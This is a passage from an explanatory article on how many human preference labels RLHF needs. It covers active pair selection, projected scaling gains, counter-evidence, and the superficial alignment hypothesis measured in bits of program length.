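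In these experiments, the researchers fixed all 300 pairs for each prompt before collecting any labels. Their proof also assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance. Both therefore describe the value of labels when the researchers don't use earlier labels to choose later pairs.

### Choosing what to ask

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a training process that selects its own comparisons. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, after SFT but before RLHF, and trained it on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt.

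A reward model trained on real human feedback made the choices in place of people. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model. It scored the two answers, and the program then drew a winner at random using the Bradley–Terry probability. The researchers compared four methods.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Which pair the judge compares | When training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model | Two random answers | Once, after all the labels |
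| Periodic RLHF | The latest policy | Two random answers | From the start again, every 25,600 labels |
| Online RLHF | The current policy | Two of 16 answers, at random | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | The two of 16 answers whose comparison is most uncertain | After every 64 labels |

Offline RLHF has an inherent weakness because its labels only cover the starting model's answers, even after the policy has learned to write better ones. Online training avoids this, but earlier versions improved for a while and then collapsed. The policy's training signal for an answer is the predicted probability that the answer beats the one it is compared with, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to every signal, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge, prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

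To find uncertain comparisons, the fourth method attaches 100 small networks to the reward model. They all learn from the same labels, but each starts from different random weights and includes a random part that never changes. They tend to agree where the labels have settled a question and to disagree elsewhere. For each prompt $x$, the policy writes 16 answers, which makes 120 possible pairs, and the method selects

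$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_z\big[P_z(y \succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

where $P_z$ is the prediction of network $z$. In other words, it asks about the pair on which the networks' predictions differ most.

This differs from picking the pair whose label is hardest to predict. If all 100 networks give each answer a 50% chance, the label contains a full bit of information, but none of it is about which network is right. If half of them give the first answer a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the label is just as unpredictable, but it provides 0.53 bits about which half is right.

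One prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative is "positive" and "Neutral." A judge could pick an answer from either pair, but only a label on the second pair gives much information about what makes an answer right.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate against the starting model that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. This measured reduction of more than tenfold reflects the whole system, including online training and the nudge as well as the choice of pairs. Online RLHF with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, so the choice of pairs explains only part of the reduction.

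The same simulated judge supplied the labels and decided the win rates, so the experiment is a fair test of how many labels a policy needs to learn one judge's preferences. It doesn't show that people would like the resulting answers. Real annotators disagree with one another and make mistakes that the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't describe. The paper also leaves out details that other teams would need to reproduce the work.

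### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion. Neither of these runs took place. The prediction comes from fitting a curve to each method's results,

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The million is five times the largest number of labels in the experiment, and the billion is 5,000 times.

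Such a projection is very sensitive to the exponents. Setting two of these curves equal shows that the label advantage grows as $n^{\,b_1/b_2-1}$, where $b_1$ is the better method's exponent. For the advantage to rise from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, $b_1/b_2$ must be about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.8, the advantage at a million labels would be about 230 times. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually approach a win rate of 100%, but either could level off earlier.

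### Poor questions and empty labels

If, as in the tenfold result, 20,000 well-chosen comparisons can train a reward model as well as 200,000, a model whose learning curve has nearly flattened at 200,000 might still have more to learn from the judge. The curve may have flattened because the model can already predict the judge's choices on the kinds of pairs being labeled. When the model predicts a choice with well-calibrated 95% confidence, the label adds only 0.29 bits of information on average.

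If one-tenth of the labels produce the same policy, each label contributes more on average, so needing fewer labels also doesn't mean that human judgment contributes less. The labels that can be left out are presumably those that a reward model or a cheap prior could have guessed. Testing a length rule on the pairs that the method selects and on random pairs from the same policy would show whether this is true. If it is, the rule should do worse on the selected pairs.

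Other evidence is mixed. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same DeepMind researchers, also reached high performance with far fewer comparisons, but it updated only the reward model and kept the language model fixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat ordinary preference datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels, which came from a model judge. Its best methods drew answers from 30 models and favoured pairs that might differ greatly in quality, rather than simply the most uncertain ones, because a policy seems to learn well from clear contrasts. The most informative pair for a reward model may therefore not be the best one for training a policy.

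The main counter-evidence is *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, and compared random pairs with pairs picked by a published selection method. Selection improved win rates little or not at all, and each round took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was stability. With one judge, Gemma 2B's average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but hardly changed with selected pairs.

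Oh and colleagues think that modern pretraining gives models so much knowledge that almost any reasonable set of comparisons will do, which would leave little for careful selection to improve. But their selection method differs from DeepMind's. It first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. A large gap often means the policy already strongly favors one answer, so these pairs may be poor choices for labeling. Their random pairs also came from the current policy, which makes that baseline similar to DeepMind's online RLHF. The two results are compatible if most of the tenfold gain came from online training. Asghari and colleagues plot a separate curve for each method but don't report how many labels the choice of pairs saves on its own.

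Choosing questions carefully is most attractive when each label is expensive. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives the example of medical assistance, where a single label may need an expert's attention. It proposes a selection method with a problem-specific mathematical guarantee on the number of labels needed.

### Adaptation in kilobytes

If pretrained models need so few labels, training after pretraining may add very little information. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which formats to use with people.

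*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces the superficial alignment hypothesis to LIMA, a 2023 project that turned a pretrained model into a strong instruction-follower with 1,000 demonstrations. A year later, a method called URIAL got a pretrained model to follow instructions without further training, using only a carefully written prompt with a few examples. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving as the number of examples grows well beyond a few. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because nobody had defined "superficial".

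Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a definition based on program length. The complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level when it can use the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

The pretrained model and standard Python libraries don't count toward the program's length. Everything else does, including the script and any examples, prompts or new weights it contains. The hypothesis is then that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Including $\delta$ in the definition answers the critics, because a task can be simple at 70% accuracy and very complex at 90%.

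No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers tried several ways of writing short ones. Some programs contain a prompt, some contain training examples, and others contain a small set of additional weights. Each program stores its text compressed using the model's own predictions. A word takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space. The program lengths they found are upper bounds, since a shorter program might exist.

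On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. If that program used a prompt, as most of the shortest programs did, the Python script accounts for 3,704 of those bits. A 499-byte program also greatly improved Olmo 3 7B's translations from English to French.

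Reaching the best performance took much larger programs. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, while SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach its peak on the same test. On instruction following, the task closest to what RLHF teaches, all three models needed more than ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their peak. That is still far less than the roughly 24 terabytes of text used to pretrain Olmo 3 7B.

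After full post-training, which includes SFT and later stages, lengthening programs beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. But SmolLM3's post-training used about 150 gigabytes of data, some of it designed for these tasks, and had already put into the weights much of what longer programs would otherwise have to supply.

### The size of 20,000 labels

A choice between two answers contains at most one bit, so the 20,000 labels in the DeepMind experiment contain at most 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. The 200,000 labels for offline RLHF contain at most 25 kilobytes. If the 20,000 labels were as noisy as those from InstructGPT's annotators, whose labels each carried 0.36 to 0.46 predictable bits, a model could learn only about one kilobyte from all 20,000.

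The labels therefore hold more information than the 545-byte program for school maths, but only a five-hundredth of the 1.25 megabytes for following instructions. This comparison is at best weak evidence that human preferences add a few kilobytes of information to a pretrained model, because the labels mean nothing without the prompts and answers they refer to.

A program that repeated the DeepMind training would also need to include the prompts. If each of the 20,000 prompts took 150 bits after compression, they would fill 375 kilobytes, 150 times as much as the labels. The answers might add almost nothing to the program's size, because it could regenerate them from the policy with the same random seed. Answers from other models would have to be stored, and the policy could learn a good deal from them even without labels. The Gemma model had also already learned from example answers during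 SFT. A win rate with a simulated judge measures something different from accuracy on maths problems or compliance with formatting rules.

Even if the few-kilobyte estimate were right, it would measure how much information the labels add, not how much they change the model's behavior. One bit can determine whether a model answers every question in English or in French, and ten bits can select one of 1,024 ways of behaving, provided the model is already capable of all of them. In the Chatbot Arena experiment described earlier, reversing just 1,000 labels made a reward model much safer.

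A preference can also be impossible to guess even when it takes few words to describe, like the rule in Wen and colleagues' test that the better poem mentions the sun.
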